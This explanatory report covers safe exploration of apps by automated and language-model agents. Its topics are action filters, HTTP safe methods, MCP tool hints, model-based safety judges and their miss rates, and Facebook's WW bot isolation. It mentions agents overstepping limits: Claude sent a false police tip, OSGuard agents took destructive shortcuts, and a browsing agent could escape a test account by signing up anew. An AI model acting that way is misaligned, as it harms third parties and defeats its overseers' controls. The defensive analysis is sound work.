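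The coding experiment suggests that agents often won't notice such mistakes themselves. Every agent looked at the inherited work, and none threw it away and started again. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, the same checks failed at the end as at the beginning, although the same agents passed most of those checks from a clean start. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. GPT-6-Sol spotted the fault more often than most of the others but still did 32 points worse than from a clean start.

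An agent that knows its records may be false might do better than the coding agents did. Those agents had no warning that anything was wrong, and a one-line record is easier to doubt than a large body of code. *EnvOS* (2026) mentions a benchmark, STALE, that tests whether agents recognise memories that are no longer valid and what they do with them.

The simplest remedy is to erase the agent's record whenever the engineer resets the phone. This removes the false statement, but it also removes everything else the agent learned, which defeats the purpose of exploring.

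Erasing the record can cause harm. Suppose the agent posts a product review and records that it did. Wiping the phone doesn't remove the review, so the record is still true. If the engineer erases the record, the next run may post another review. The engineer should reset records about the phone along with the phone, but keep records about a server until someone resets the server. The agent therefore has to record where each change happened.

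A better record would also include the conditions under which the agent saw the result. "With no notes in the app, a search for 'milk' found nothing" remains true after the reset. But the agent has to identify which conditions matter, and it may miss one, such as a filter that hides some of the notes.

The most reliable remedy is to repeat the observation. After the reset, the agent searches for a word it can see in one of the dummy notes, and corrects the record if the search works. If restoring the phone takes 30 seconds and repeating the steps takes another 30, checking 40 records takes 40 minutes. An engineer who can't spare the time should start with the records that say a feature doesn't work, because the agent is least likely to test those again by chance.

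The agent can also leave Delete All until last, so that it tries search while the notes are still there and never makes the false record. This takes no extra work, but the agent must recognise a destructive button before pressing it.

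## TESTAR and web crawlers: recognising dangerous actions before taking them

An action filter is a rule that stops an explorer from taking certain actions. It only works if something recognises dangerous actions in advance. A tester can list dangerous labels, the software can mark which of its actions are safe, or a language model can judge each action as it comes up. Language models avoid many of the mistakes that come from relying on a list of labels, but even those with the best published results would let too many dangerous actions through on a long run with live accounts.

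### A list of labels

TESTAR is an open-source tool that tests desktop and web applications through their graphical interfaces. It works out which actions are possible by reading the items on the screen, either through the interface that screen readers use or through a browser's automation interface, whereas Monkey taps random points. It then removes the actions the tester has excluded and, by default, picks one of the rest at random.

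The tester excludes actions with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. If a button's label matches, TESTAR won't click it. Testers typically exclude Close, which ends the run; Print, which wastes paper; and Log out, which shuts the tool out of most of the application. As with MonkeyLives, the usual motive is to keep the test going, but the same pattern can also exclude Delete or Send.

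Other tools have similar rules. Crawljax, which explores web applications, lets testers forbid clicks on links with particular text. ByteDance's Fastbot, which tests Android apps, reads a file of items to avoid and can identify an item by its place in the screen's layout, so it can exclude a button that has no text.

*Machine Learning and Evolutionary Computing for GUI-based Regression Testing (2018)* includes the log of a generated test that shows why testers want such a filter. The test signs in to an address book, closes an inner window, types "ainategrump" into a text box, adds an address, and two steps later clicks "Delete address". A filter on "close" and "delete" would have blocked at least three of the 16 steps. To catch the inner window's close button, though, it would have had to check the button's internal name, because the button has a symbol instead of text.

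### One pattern, six buttons

Suppose a tester uses this pattern, which ignores capital letters and allows any text before or after the listed words:

```
(?i).*(close|print|log ?out|delete).*
```

| Button | What it does | Filter's decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account | Deletes the account | Block | Yes |
| Log out | Ends the session | Block | Yes |
| Next | Shows the next page | Allow | Yes |
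| A bin icon with no label | Deletes a note | Allow | No, a miss |
| Löschen (German for "delete") | Deletes a note | Allow | No, a miss |
| Delete filter | Shows all the search results again | Block | No, a false alarm |

The tester can fix some of these mistakes. Adding "löschen" to the blocked words catches the German button, and blocking every unlabelled button catches the bin, though it also blocks every unlabelled Back arrow. "Delete filter" is harder to handle because an exception for it would be fine in a shopping app, but in an email app a button with the same label may delete a rule that sorts incoming mail.

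Checking the list against the application before the run helps. TESTAR's tutorial describes a Spy mode that opens the application and shows which items and actions the tool has detected. The tester can use it to look for dangerous buttons that the pattern misses, but only on the screens the tester thinks to visit, and an exploration agent is meant to find the others.

Instructions to a language model can have the same gap. Claude had an incomplete list of forbidden actions when it sent the false police tip in July 2026. Unlike a regular expression, a model can at least apply a general rule to a case that nobody listed.

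### The links that deleted accounts

Testers would not need to guess from labels if the software declared which actions were safe. The web has had a convention for this since the 1990s, but in 2005 a Google program showed that many sites ignored it.

Google Web Accelerator made browsing feel faster by prefetching, or requesting the pages a user might visit next by following a page's links before the user clicked them. According to eWeek, the software company 37signals blocked the program after finding that it was triggering links that performed critical functions, such as deleting accounts. A few users of the company's Basecamp and Backpack applications complained that their accounts had disappeared.

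The fault is easy to see in a page's code. Here are two ways to build a Delete button:

```
<a href="/notes/12/delete"
   onclick="return confirm('Delete this note?')">Delete</a>

<form method="post" action="/notes/12/delete">
  <button>Delete</button>
</form>
```

The first version is an ordinary link. When a person clicks it, the browser asks for confirmation and then requests the address, and the server deletes the note. The accelerator requested the address without clicking, so the confirmation box never appeared, as the programmer Ian Bicking pointed out at the time. The second version is a form, which a prefetching program does not submit.

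Search crawlers had been following links for years with much less trouble, largely because they had no accounts. A Delete link usually appears only after someone signs in, and the accelerator made its requests from the signed-in user's browser. An exploration agent with an account can reach such links too.

### Safe and unsafe requests

Every request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch pages, has a method. GET requests a page, POST submits data for the server to process, and DELETE requests that the server remove something. RFC 9110, the current standard, classifies GET and three less common methods as safe, meaning that the client isn't requesting any change. According to the standard, one reason for the distinction is that crawlers and prefetching programs should be able to use safe methods without causing harm.

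The rule that caught developers out in 2005 was already in the HTTP/1.0 specification, which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* reproduces. It said that GET should never do anything except retrieve. If an address such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, RFC 9110 also requires the site's owner to disable that action for GET requests.

Google had followed the convention, but many developers had not. *Google Web Accelerator and the dangers of prefetching*, a developer's post, complains that Google assumed sites didn't use GET links for actions when most did. Bicking argued that a rule about what sites should do doesn't show what they do. Mozilla's browser prefetched more safely because it mostly fetched only links that sites had marked for prefetching. Google said it would notify the affected sites and work on a fix. When the program came back, Bicking complained in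 *Google at it again* that it still fetched links such as "delete this" and "logout".

Bicking seems right about the practical question. The users who lost their accounts had not written the faulty links, and it didn't help them that Google was right under the standard. The benefit of prefetching was also doubtful. Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalls that specialists in web caching had concluded, after years of research in the 1990s, that prefetching on shared caches wasn't worth the overhead.

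### Filtering by method

A tester can use the HTTP convention to filter actions by placing a proxy, a program between the explorer and the internet, that passes on GET requests and blocks the others. This handles the bin icon and the German button correctly if both send a POST or DELETE request, because the filter doesn't depend on the label. The proxy blocks the request after the explorer has pressed the button but before the request reaches the server.

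But a filter that blocks POST requests still fails on sites that delete things through GET links. It also raises many false alarms, because lots of sites use POST for complicated searches that don't fit well in a web address. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method for such searches. QUERY carries data as POST does, but indicates that the client isn't requesting a change. A filter could let QUERY requests through once sites have adopted the method.

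Modern pages also send requests on their own. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* reports that even Google's crawlers now send POST requests, and occasionally PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests when code running in the page triggers them. It warns that blocking some methods can stop such pages from displaying properly. An explorer behind a proxy that blocks these methods may therefore see a blank screen and learn nothing about the application.

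### Hints from tools that agents call

Some agents don't press buttons at all. They call tools, such as a function that deletes a file, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface between AI applications and outside software. A tool's developer can attach hints about what it does. The Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) lists four, along with the value that an application should assume if a hint is missing:

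| Hint | What it declares | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

These defaults treat an MCP tool as destructive if its developer writes no hints. They are more cautious than the web's defaults, which treat an ordinary link as safe even if its developer never thought about HTTP methods.

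The Model Context Protocol's specification requires applications to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Its software documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says applications should never decide whether to use a tool based on hints from an untrusted server. This is because a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. The blog recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever someone needs a guarantee.

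That makes the hints useful mainly against honest mistakes, and only if developers fill them in. According to the blog, many servers have none, so an application that follows the defaults will issue some warnings only because a developer left out a hint. The blog adds that applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults, which is understandable, since users soon tire of warnings about harmless tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on public MCP servers and found the hints in wide use, but concluded that they are too coarse to express fully, for example, whether and how an application could reverse an action.

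A hint also describes a tool, not a particular call. The same database tool can count the customers or delete them, depending on the command the agent sends. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) try to address this by using rules based on the command to sort calls into five classes, according to how far they can be undone. When they compared their classes with the hints for 481 tools, 118 differed. The hints were more cautious for 85 tools and less cautious for 33.

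The classes are drafts, so this isn't an error rate for the hints. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft. The disagreement suggests that it is hard to judge whether an action can be undone, even for a person with the tool's description and plenty of time.

### Asking a language model

Most buttons on a phone or computer screen have no declaration, so an agent's developer may ask a language model to judge them. A current model would have little trouble with the six buttons above, since it can recognise a bin, read German and see that "Delete filter" belongs to a list of search results. Buttons are harder to judge when their effects can't be inferred from anything on the screen.

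In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang and colleagues collected 209 usable recordings of people taking consequential actions in mobile apps. Annotators sorted them by whether an AI system could safely go ahead, should ask first, or should leave the action to a person. The best of five models from 2024 agreed with the annotators 58% of the time, a poor result given that always answering "ask first" would have scored 49%. One model rated clearing a calculator's history as significant even though the history was empty. The annotators disagreed about how much some actions mattered, so no model could have matched them all.

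Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, built a larger test from 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Annotators gave each action one of three labels:

- **Safe:** nothing lasting happens, as when someone types a review without posting it.
- **Low risk:** the effect is minor, reversible and limited to the user, as when someone adds an item to a basket.
- **High risk:** the effect is significant or irreversible, or may reach other people, as when someone posts the review or sends an email.

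Leading models of the time averaged under 60% accuracy. After Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on part of the data, its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught rose from 20% to 76%.

The trained model did worst on unfamiliar kinds of website, where an exploration agent would need it most. It caught 90% of high-risk actions on new websites from categories included in its training, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which Zheng and colleagues had left out. It also rated a "Checkout" button as high risk, although pressing it often just opens the next page of a form.

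The annotators also sometimes had to carry out an action to find out how risky it was, and could then correct their label. If trained people can't always tell from the screen how risky an action is, a better model won't always be able to either, unless it already has information about the site.

### Newer judges, and what they have to know

Results from 2026 are better, though they depend heavily on the test. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave models an instruction, a screen and a proposed action, and asked them whether the action was appropriate, irrelevant or unsafe. The best model classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly.

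They then used that model to supervise an agent on 45 computer tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. One task was to clear the YouTube history from a browser while keeping the rest of the history. The agent finished 17 tasks unsafely without supervision and 15 with it, and the supervisor also stopped one run that would have succeeded. The improvement was small even though the supervisor was right four times out of five. "Clear history" looks like a sensible step towards the goal, and whether it does harm depends on what else is in the list.

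Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) give the best recent figures in *MobileGrail*. They built 32 phone apps that record what each action changes, so they could label an action as a violation because of what it did rather than how it looked. Their test has 210 runs that go wrong, each paired with a harmless run that performs the same operations with the user's permission. Gemini 3.8 Flash let through 3.4% of the violating steps and interrupted 7.6% of the harmless runs. They also trained a much smaller model to run on the phone itself, so that private screens never leave the device. That model let through 20.3% of the violating steps and interrupted 15.7% of the harmless runs.

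This test is easier than judging an exploration agent for two reasons. Gemini had a long prompt with rules and examples for particular apps, which a developer can't write for an app nobody has explored yet. The judge also knew what the user had asked for, which mattered a great deal. The team made 35 pairs of identical actions, one with permission and one without. A version of their model that tracked permissions judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 for a version that didn't.

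An exploration agent has no user request to compare its actions with, so its developer has to supply a substitute, such as "change nothing outside the test account". To apply that rule, the judge has to know which actions affect anything outside the account, which is often what the agent is trying to find out.

*SeerGuard (2026)* has a model predict the next screen before the agent acts, and blocks the action if the predicted result looks unsafe. This should help with buttons like Checkout. But the agent explores an app because the model can't always predict the next screen, so the predictions are least reliable for the buttons the agent most needs to try.

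### What the errors add up to over 500 actions

How much harm gets through depends on how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. In *From Interaction to Impact*, annotators rated 1.86% of the recorded phone tasks in one existing collection, and 7.80% in another, as having at least a moderate impact. These are shares of whole tasks, not single taps, so they are only a rough guide. If the same shares held for actions, a run of 500 actions would include about 9 or 39 dangerous ones.

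| Judge | Dangerous actions it misses | Expected misses out of 9 | Expected misses out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with rules for the apps | 3.4% | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| MobileGrail's on-phone model | 20.3% | 1.8 | 7.9 |
| WebGuard's trained model | 24% | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| The same model on unfamiliar kinds of site | 33% | 3.0 | 12.9 |

The rows can't be compared fairly, because the studies define danger differently and the violations in the MobileGrail test came from attacks constructed for the purpose. But if even the best judge's errors are independent, its chance of missing at least one of 39 dangerous actions is 1 − 0.966^39, or about 74%. With 9 dangerous actions, the chance is about 27%.

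To have a 99% chance of catching all 39 dangerous actions, the judge could miss only about one in 3,900, but Gemini missed about one in 29.

Real errors probably aren't independent. A judge that mistakes one app's Send button for a harmless Next button will tend to repeat the mistake whenever the agent returns to that screen. So some runs will have no accidents and others will have the same accident many times, which is another reason to limit repeats.

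A developer can also make the judge stricter, so that it misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more actions overall. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the risk of each phone action and sets the blocking threshold with a statistical guarantee on the harmful actions that get through. This is better than choosing a threshold by intuition, but such guarantees rely on new actions resembling the examples used to set the threshold, and actions in a new app may not resemble them.

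### What a strict filter hides

How much a false alarm limits exploration depends on what lies behind the blocked button. Suppose a shop app leads from a product page to the basket, then to the address form, the payment form, and a final "Place order" button. A filter that blocks only "Place order" hides the confirmation page. One that blocks "Checkout" also hides both forms, although viewing them does no harm. One that blocks even low-risk actions stops the agent at "Add to basket", so it learns almost nothing about buying, which its users will probably ask it to do.

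Like the monkey checks in Android, a filter for exploration should therefore block actions as late as it safely can. During a user's task, by contrast, the MobileGrail team lets its model intervene at any point after the agent departs from what the user authorised, which makes sense when the agent is already about to send something to the wrong recipient.

Blocking late is also risky because it leaves only one chance to recognise the final step, which isn't always obvious. "Send" opens a confirmation box in some apps and sends the money in others. Zhang, Li and Chen concluded that a small model couldn't be expected to know which, and chose not to penalise theirs for calling such a button unsafe. An exploration agent that expects a confirmation box will sometimes send the money instead.

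Asking a person for approval is the usual compromise, but it can produce too many requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded agent runs, containing 8,761 tool calls, against several approval rules. A simple rule requiring approval for every action except reading would have caused 1,895 interruptions. At that rate, 500 calls would produce about 108 approval requests, and a person who has already approved a hundred is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

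It makes more sense to match the filter's strictness to the account. On a mock server or a closed test account, the filter can be loose, because a mistaken order reaches nobody. On a live account, it should always block the final button, without using a model to judge whether the order is probably fine. The agent can still learn a good deal about a blocked button from the app's help pages or the summary that many shops show above "Place order", but it won't learn what happens when the payment fails.

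## Facebook's simulated users: separating bots from people on a live platform

An action filter has to recognise a dangerous button before the explorer presses it. A platform's owner can instead prevent the button from affecting anyone outside the test. Facebook did this for WW, a system in which simulated users message, befriend and try to scam one another on the company's real code. An outsider can copy some of WW's safeguards, but the most important one works only on the platform's own servers.

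### How WW works

Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe WW as a scaled-down simulation of Facebook. The idea came from observing many runs of Sapienz, the company's search-based testing tool. Ordinary tests usually follow one user and avoid contact between test accounts, because contact makes the results less predictable. WW encourages contact because some faults appear only when users interact.

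Each bot is a program that controls a test account. Simulating a scam takes at least two bots. One learns by trial and error, with a reward for finding suitable victims, and the other follows fixed rules to imitate a likely victim. When one bot messages another, the message passes through the same back-end code as a real user's message.

WW uses Facebook's real code, several hundred million lines of it, so its engineers have to find a way to separate bots from people. A conventional simulation would keep the bots away from real users automatically, because it would replace Facebook with a simplified model. But like MobileGym's imitation apps, that model would be poor for finding faults.

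The bots of 2020 called Facebook's internal functions directly, without using its screens or sending web requests. This made them faster, but they couldn't find a fault in a button or a menu.

### Read-only, writer and fully isolated bots

Ahlgren and colleagues define three kinds of bot by what they can read and change:

- A **read-only bot** can observe the platform but can't change it, so it can potentially work with real users' data.
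- A **writer bot** can change the platform, for instance by sending a friend request.
- A **fully isolated bot** can neither read nor change anything that would affect a real user's experience.

A bot is fully isolated from real users if it can reach only other bots, however many messages it sends. Facebook's engineers generate large artificial social networks for this purpose. Inside one, a bot can do anything without further restrictions.

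The company's public statements were simpler. Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* (2020) says that bots can't interact with or affect real users. (Facebook, the company, renamed itself Meta in 2021.) VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built to bug-test its platform* (2020) mentions an exception for read-only bots, which have "privacy-preserving" access to the real Facebook. Read-only access limits the damage a bot can do, but people might still object to a bot reading their posts, so privacy needs separate protection.

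### Why opening a message is an action

In WW, an action may change the platform's state, but an observation doesn't. Some operations that look like observations also change the state. Opening a message, for example, shows its text but also marks it as read. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore split this operation in two. Fetching the message is an action, which happens once, and reading the fetched message is an observation, which a bot can repeat.

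The same split applies to ordinary screens:

| Screen | What fetching it may change | What the explorer can safely repeat |
|---|---|---|
| An email | The app marks it as read, and loading its images may tell the sender that someone opened it | Rereading a saved copy of the text |
| A profile on a professional network | The site may tell the profile's owner who visited | Rereading a saved copy of the profile |
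| The first page of a checkout | The shop may reserve an item, or later email a reminder about the abandoned basket | Rereading the saved prices and delivery options |

HTTP's safe methods don't settle the question, because a site can make any of these changes in response to a GET request.

By the strict definition, a read-only bot can't open an unread message, because opening it marks it as read. Facebook could write a function that returns the message without marking it, but an agent using someone else's app has only the app's own buttons. Telling the agent not to change anything therefore doesn't make it read-only. The agent can reduce its effects by saving each screen when it first appears and consulting the copy afterwards, since checking a profile 20 times in the app may count as 20 visits.

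### Layers of isolation

If a bot tries to send a friend request to a real user, Facebook's privacy rules can stop it. Every item on the platform already has rules about who may see or use it, and the engineers use such rules to keep test accounts apart from real ones. The check runs on the server, so it applies however the bot chose the recipient.

This reuse is risky because engineers also train WW's bots to break privacy rules, for example by trying to see another bot's private photos. A fault that exposes a bot's photos might also expose a real user's, so a bot could find the fault and get past the separation from real users at the same time.

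That makes a second barrier valuable. WW's bots reach the platform only through a layer of code called the mechanism, which determines what each bot can do and observe, and how often. If the mechanism gives a bot no function for sending friend requests, the request never reaches Facebook's code. Blocking actions this way is also easier than filtering button labels, because the bot calls a named function and there is no need to predict what a tap will do.

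Engineers also use the mechanism to try out product changes. An engineer could cap the number of strangers a bot may message each day and see whether the scammers find fewer victims, without changing the real platform. *Facebook builds bots so it can watch how they harass each other* (Smith, 2020) quotes an interview in which Mark Harman, one of WW's developers, compared such restrictions to speed bumps.

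Bots can distort the company's statistics even with the privacy rules and the mechanism in place. Suppose a shop has 10,000 visits a day and 300 purchases, a rate of 3%. If bots add 1,000 visits without buying, the rate falls to 2.7%, and a manager may cancel a good redesign. The platform therefore has to separate bot activity from human activity. Facebook already had switches in its code that could do this with few changes. Even read-only bots need this layer, because their visits can distort the statistics without changing anyone's account.

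Finally, bots could crash the platform or slow it down for everyone by using too much computing power. Ahlgren and colleagues list protection against this as a requirement for isolation, but give little detail about how WW provides it. Privacy rules wouldn't prevent the problem, since bots can overload a server with requests that the rules permit.

Uber's *Shifting E2E Testing Left* describes a similar approach, in which services handle test traffic and real traffic together. Most side effects stay within the test user's account, but matching a rider with a driver involves two accounts, and a test rider shouldn't be matched with a real driver. For such cases, Uber either sends test traffic to a separate data store or labels the test records in the shared database and filters them out. Separate storage seems safer, because a query that omits the filter could mix test and real records.

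### Faults that need more than one user

Ahlgren and colleagues call faults that arise through interactions between users "social bugs". On Messenger, Facebook's chat app, they found that having bots regularly message one another was enough to reveal some of these bugs. The bugs showed up as a drop in the total number of messages sent, which a test of a single user could easily miss.

Up to 25% of the highest-impact production bugs they analysed were social. At least 10% of those had a suitable automated oracle, a way for software to decide whether the result was wrong. If 50 of 200 serious bugs were social, WW could be expected to check automatically for at least five of them. That is a small share of the total, and WW took more computing power than any other kind of testing at Facebook, but a bug that affects a platform with billions of users can justify it.

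### From research project to everyday testing

In July 2020 Facebook still described the project as research only. A year later, *Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reported more than 40 automated tests of WW itself. These tests check how results relate to one another, because nobody knows exactly what a simulation should produce. For example, a test might check that adding scammers doesn't reduce the number of scams.

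When the simulation ran online, about half of the tests were flaky, meaning their results could change even if the code didn't. None were flaky in an offline mode. The live platform's code and data change constantly, which probably explains much of the difference. Using the real platform makes a simulation more realistic but a failure harder to interpret.

In 2022 engineers used WW to test how Facebook handles reports of harmful content. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in which one bot shares a live video and another reports it for unauthorised sales. The report enters the same review system as a real one, where a third bot takes the place of the human reviewer and decides to delete the video. The test passes if the video disappears.

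Without the reviewer bot, a made-up report could take up an employee's time while real reports waited, even if ordinary users never saw the video. To keep the test isolated, engineers therefore have to trace where each action leads and provide a stand-in for everyone who would have to deal with it.

ALPACAS, the tool that wrote these tests, worked from records of how the company had handled real reports. It produced 2,464 candidate tests, which passed 31% of the time on average. Tuli and colleagues kept the 39 most reliable, which passed 99.84% of the time. Because these tests rarely fail, a failure is worth investigating, but they acknowledge that selecting tests this way may discard those that cover the system's least predictable parts.

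### Accounts with friends and a history

WW also improved testing through the screen. *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes how WW's bots first build up posts, friendships and messages among themselves. Sapienz then signs in to the real phone apps with the bots' accounts and explores the apps by tapping and scrolling. Using accounts to separate bots from people therefore also works for a tool that uses the screen.

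It also largely removes the dilemma that K-9 Mail presented in 2015, because Sapienz gets an account full of contacts who are all test users.

Across ten builds of five apps in 2023, Sapienz found 560 crashes with these accounts and 260 with empty ones. That is an increase of 115%, but Facebook's Android app accounted for 266 of the 300 additional crashes. In the other four apps combined, the increase was 24%. Coverage rose in all five apps, by 38% overall on one of the two measures. Empty accounts still reached some screens that the others missed, such as the welcome screens for new users.

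Testing gradually uses these accounts up. After Sapienz has opened every new message and notification, the next run has none left to open, so Alshahwan and colleagues retire each account after a set number of runs. Taps that seem only to observe the app are actions too, because they change the account.

Employees can use the simulated accounts too. By August 2023, about 21,000 people at Meta had taken one over in a network of more than 80,000 test users. Employees can switch between their personal account and a test account with one click, but someone who forgets to switch could post test content to real friends. The server can't prevent that mistake, because the personal account is supposed to be able to reach those friends.

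### Did the isolation ever fail?

None of these papers reports a WW bot reaching a real user. Alshahwan and colleagues describe the test users as "completely isolated", but their experiments measured coverage and crashes, not isolation. WW's growth to this size without a reported accident is some evidence that the isolation works, but the evidence comes from the company that built the system, and an outsider can't check whether there were unreported accidents.

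The closest documented failure involved a different system, which tests Facebook's back-end services with random requests. Facebook's *Autonomous testing* (2021) describes how data on test failures reached the company's monitoring software, which treated them as failures of the live service and raised false alarms. Users saw nothing, but the alarms could have sent engineers looking for a fault in the wrong place.

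That system now allows network traffic known to be read-only and connections to destinations that a service's owner has marked safe. It diverts standard internal calls to a mock that can imitate any service, and blocks everything else. With these rules, Facebook could test about a third of its services without human help. Some of the others stopped working when the rules cut them off from services they needed.

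A simple test of WW's isolation would be to create decoy accounts, treat them as real users, and train bots to contact them. Any message that arrived would reveal a gap before it affected a real user. The decoys would need the same settings as ordinary accounts, or the test might miss gaps that affect those accounts.

### A language-model agent inside the walls

Isolation on the server works as well for a language-model agent as for a simple bot. The agent may write a convincing friend request, but it can only send it to other test accounts. This is a big advantage over a filter that uses a model to judge each tap, because the agent's mistakes don't weaken the server's rules.

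An agent with a browser can get around its account's restrictions in ways that WW's early bots couldn't. It can follow a link in a post to an outside website and fill in a form there, where Facebook's rules don't apply. It can also log out and create an ordinary account, which wouldn't have a test account's restrictions. So besides restricting the account, the engineer should limit which sites the browser can reach and block the sign-up page.

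### What an outsider can copy

An outsider doesn't control the server, which rules out some of WW's safeguards and weakens others:

| Safeguard | What the platform's owner can do | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted accounts | Prevent test accounts from contacting real users | Use restricted accounts if the owner offers them |
| Limits on actions | Remove a function from the mechanism | Filter taps, or use an official programming interface with limited permissions |
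| Separate metrics | Label bot activity and exclude it | Ask the owner to exclude the agent's accounts |
| Protection against overload | Limit the bots' total use of the servers | Limit the agent's own requests |
| Stand-ins for people | Replace anyone in the process, including staff | Replace only people whose accounts the tester controls |

An outside tester can best imitate WW with a small group of their own accounts. They can exchange messages between two email accounts for a few days, which gives an agent messages to open and an account to reply to. But the server doesn't stop the agent from entering a stranger's address. The tester can add a rule that checks the recipient before each message is sent. This rule is easier to write for an official programming interface than for taps on a screen, because the interface has a separate field for the recipient.

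Creating spare accounts can also break a platform's rules. Facebook's *Test Users* describes an approved alternative that Facebook has offered outside developers. These test accounts can interact only with one another and with people who have a role in developing the app, and Facebook exempts them from its detection of fake accounts. An app can have at most ten, which is far too few to match WW's population but enough to test a message or a friend request.

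Developers may use these test users to test how an app connects to Facebook, but not to let an agent learn Facebook itself. As of April 2026, Facebook had also suspended the creation of new test users, a change it described as temporary. Existing test users were not supposed to be affected. Outside developers can therefore lose their means of keeping tests separate from real users when the platform changes its policy.

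Some researchers don't isolate their agents this way. *AgentA/B* (2025) places language-model agents with different personas on live websites to compare page designs. This lets researchers use the real site instead of building a copy. But the site's server processes an agent's order or message like anyone else's unless the owner has arranged otherwise, so the researchers have to prevent those actions themselves.

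### Test environments on offer in 2025 and 2026

Business software often comes with places to practise. The payment company Stripe offers sandboxes in which special card numbers imitate successful and declined payments without moving money. An agent can therefore learn what happens when a payment fails, which it couldn't learn safely on a live checkout. Shopify lets developers create trial shops and place test orders in them.

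Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers, lets companies work in separate copies of their systems and has added tools for testing AI agents there. A copy may include real customers' email addresses, so new copies block most outgoing email by default. This is a sensible precaution, because working in a copy protects the original records but doesn't by itself stop test emails from reaching real customers.

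These environments mainly serve developers and business customers. A shop that uses Stripe can let an agent practise on a test version of its checkout, but a stranger's agent visiting the public site gets the live version. Most consumer apps and public web forms offer outsiders no practice version. An operator who wants an agent to explore one of them can ask the owner for a test account, use an imitation such as MobileGym, or stop the agent before it submits anything.

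## Language-model agents that explore apps to learn them

Facebook can isolate WW's bots because it runs the servers. Most exploration agents work on other companies' apps, so safety depends heavily on how the agent chooses its taps and what it does after a bad one. Researchers adapted many of their methods for this from testing tools, and several built directly on DroidBot. Neither DroidBot nor most of the later agents have a measure of harm.

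### From DroidBot to AutoDroid

*DroidBot-GPT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets ChatGPT choose the inputs DroidBot sends to an app. DroidBot reads the items on the screen, and the system turns them into a sentence that numbers the possible actions. ChatGPT receives this sentence with the user's task and a list of earlier actions, and replies with a number. If it picks a text box, the system prompts it again for the text to type.

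The system attempted 33 tasks in 17 open-source apps without exploring the apps first, and it completed 13. In a weather app, for example, it failed to turn off the wind direction display because nothing on the opening screen showed that the switch was in the settings.

ChatGPT sometimes replied with a sentence instead of a number, and the system then took the first choice mentioned in the sentence. This is risky, since a reply like "Not 3, because that deletes the account" would presumably make the system press 3.

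*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) added the missing exploration. Yuanchun Li, who helped create DroidBot, worked on both systems. AutoDroid first clicks buttons at random and records a UI transition graph. A language model then uses the graph to describe what each button could accomplish, and the system stores each description with the taps that lead to the button. When a user asks for something, AutoDroid finds the most similar entries and uses them to add hints to the buttons on the screen.

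Suppose the user wants to remove every event from a calendar. The button for this is in the settings, so AutoDroid adds a hint to "More options" that it leads there. With GPT-4, AutoDroid completed 71.3% of 158 tasks in 13 apps.

Today's models are far better than the ones these systems used, but later systems still let a model choose the taps and still build a memory from exploration.

### AppAgent: learning on the way to a goal

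In AutoDroid, the model read the results of a random walk. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AppAgent*, had the model do the exploring:

1. The agent receives a screenshot with a number on each item it can use, and a file that describes those items.
2. It chooses to tap, press and hold, swipe, type or go back.
3. It compares the screenshots from before and after the action, and writes a note on what the item does. If it uses the item again, it revises the note.
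4. It repeats this until it has completed an assigned task, or has taken 40 steps.

Zhang and colleagues give the agent a task so that it spends its time on the parts of the app that matter. The task also largely determines the side effects of exploring. An agent that learns Google Maps by looking up a route changes very little, but one that learns Gmail by emailing someone will have sent an email by the time it finishes exploring.

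The test apps included Gmail, Telegram, Twitter and the shopping app Temu. The agent's success on 45 tasks in nine apps depended heavily on its notes:

| Notes the agent could consult | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 (48.9%) |
| From its own exploration | 33 (73.3%) |
| From watching a person use the app | 38 (84.4%) |
| Written by a person | 43 (95.6%) |

Watching a person worked better than exploring, and it is also safer, because the only side effects come from actions the person chose to take. A demonstration therefore seems the better way to teach an agent features such as payments and messages. However, it takes someone's time, and the notes cover only what that person did.

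Zhang and colleagues say that working through the screen improves security because the agent doesn't need deep access to the phone's system. This removes one risk, but an agent using only the screen can still do almost anything the signed-in user can, including buying things and deleting the account.

### LLM-Explorer: a random choice from a good list

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) designed *LLM-Explorer* to choose most actions at random instead of with a model. They argue that an explorer mainly needs a good record of what it has already tried. Asking a model to choose every tap is slow and expensive, and they expect a model to favour an app's main features over its obscure ones.

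When LLM-Explorer meets a new kind of screen, it sends a text description to a language model, which groups the items that do the same thing, such as the days in a calendar. Each group becomes one action on a list, marked "unexplored". The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an unexplored action at random from the current screen. If there are none, it picks one from anywhere in the app and uses its map to get there.
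2. If the action involves a text box, it asks the model what to type.
3. It performs the action and marks it as explored.
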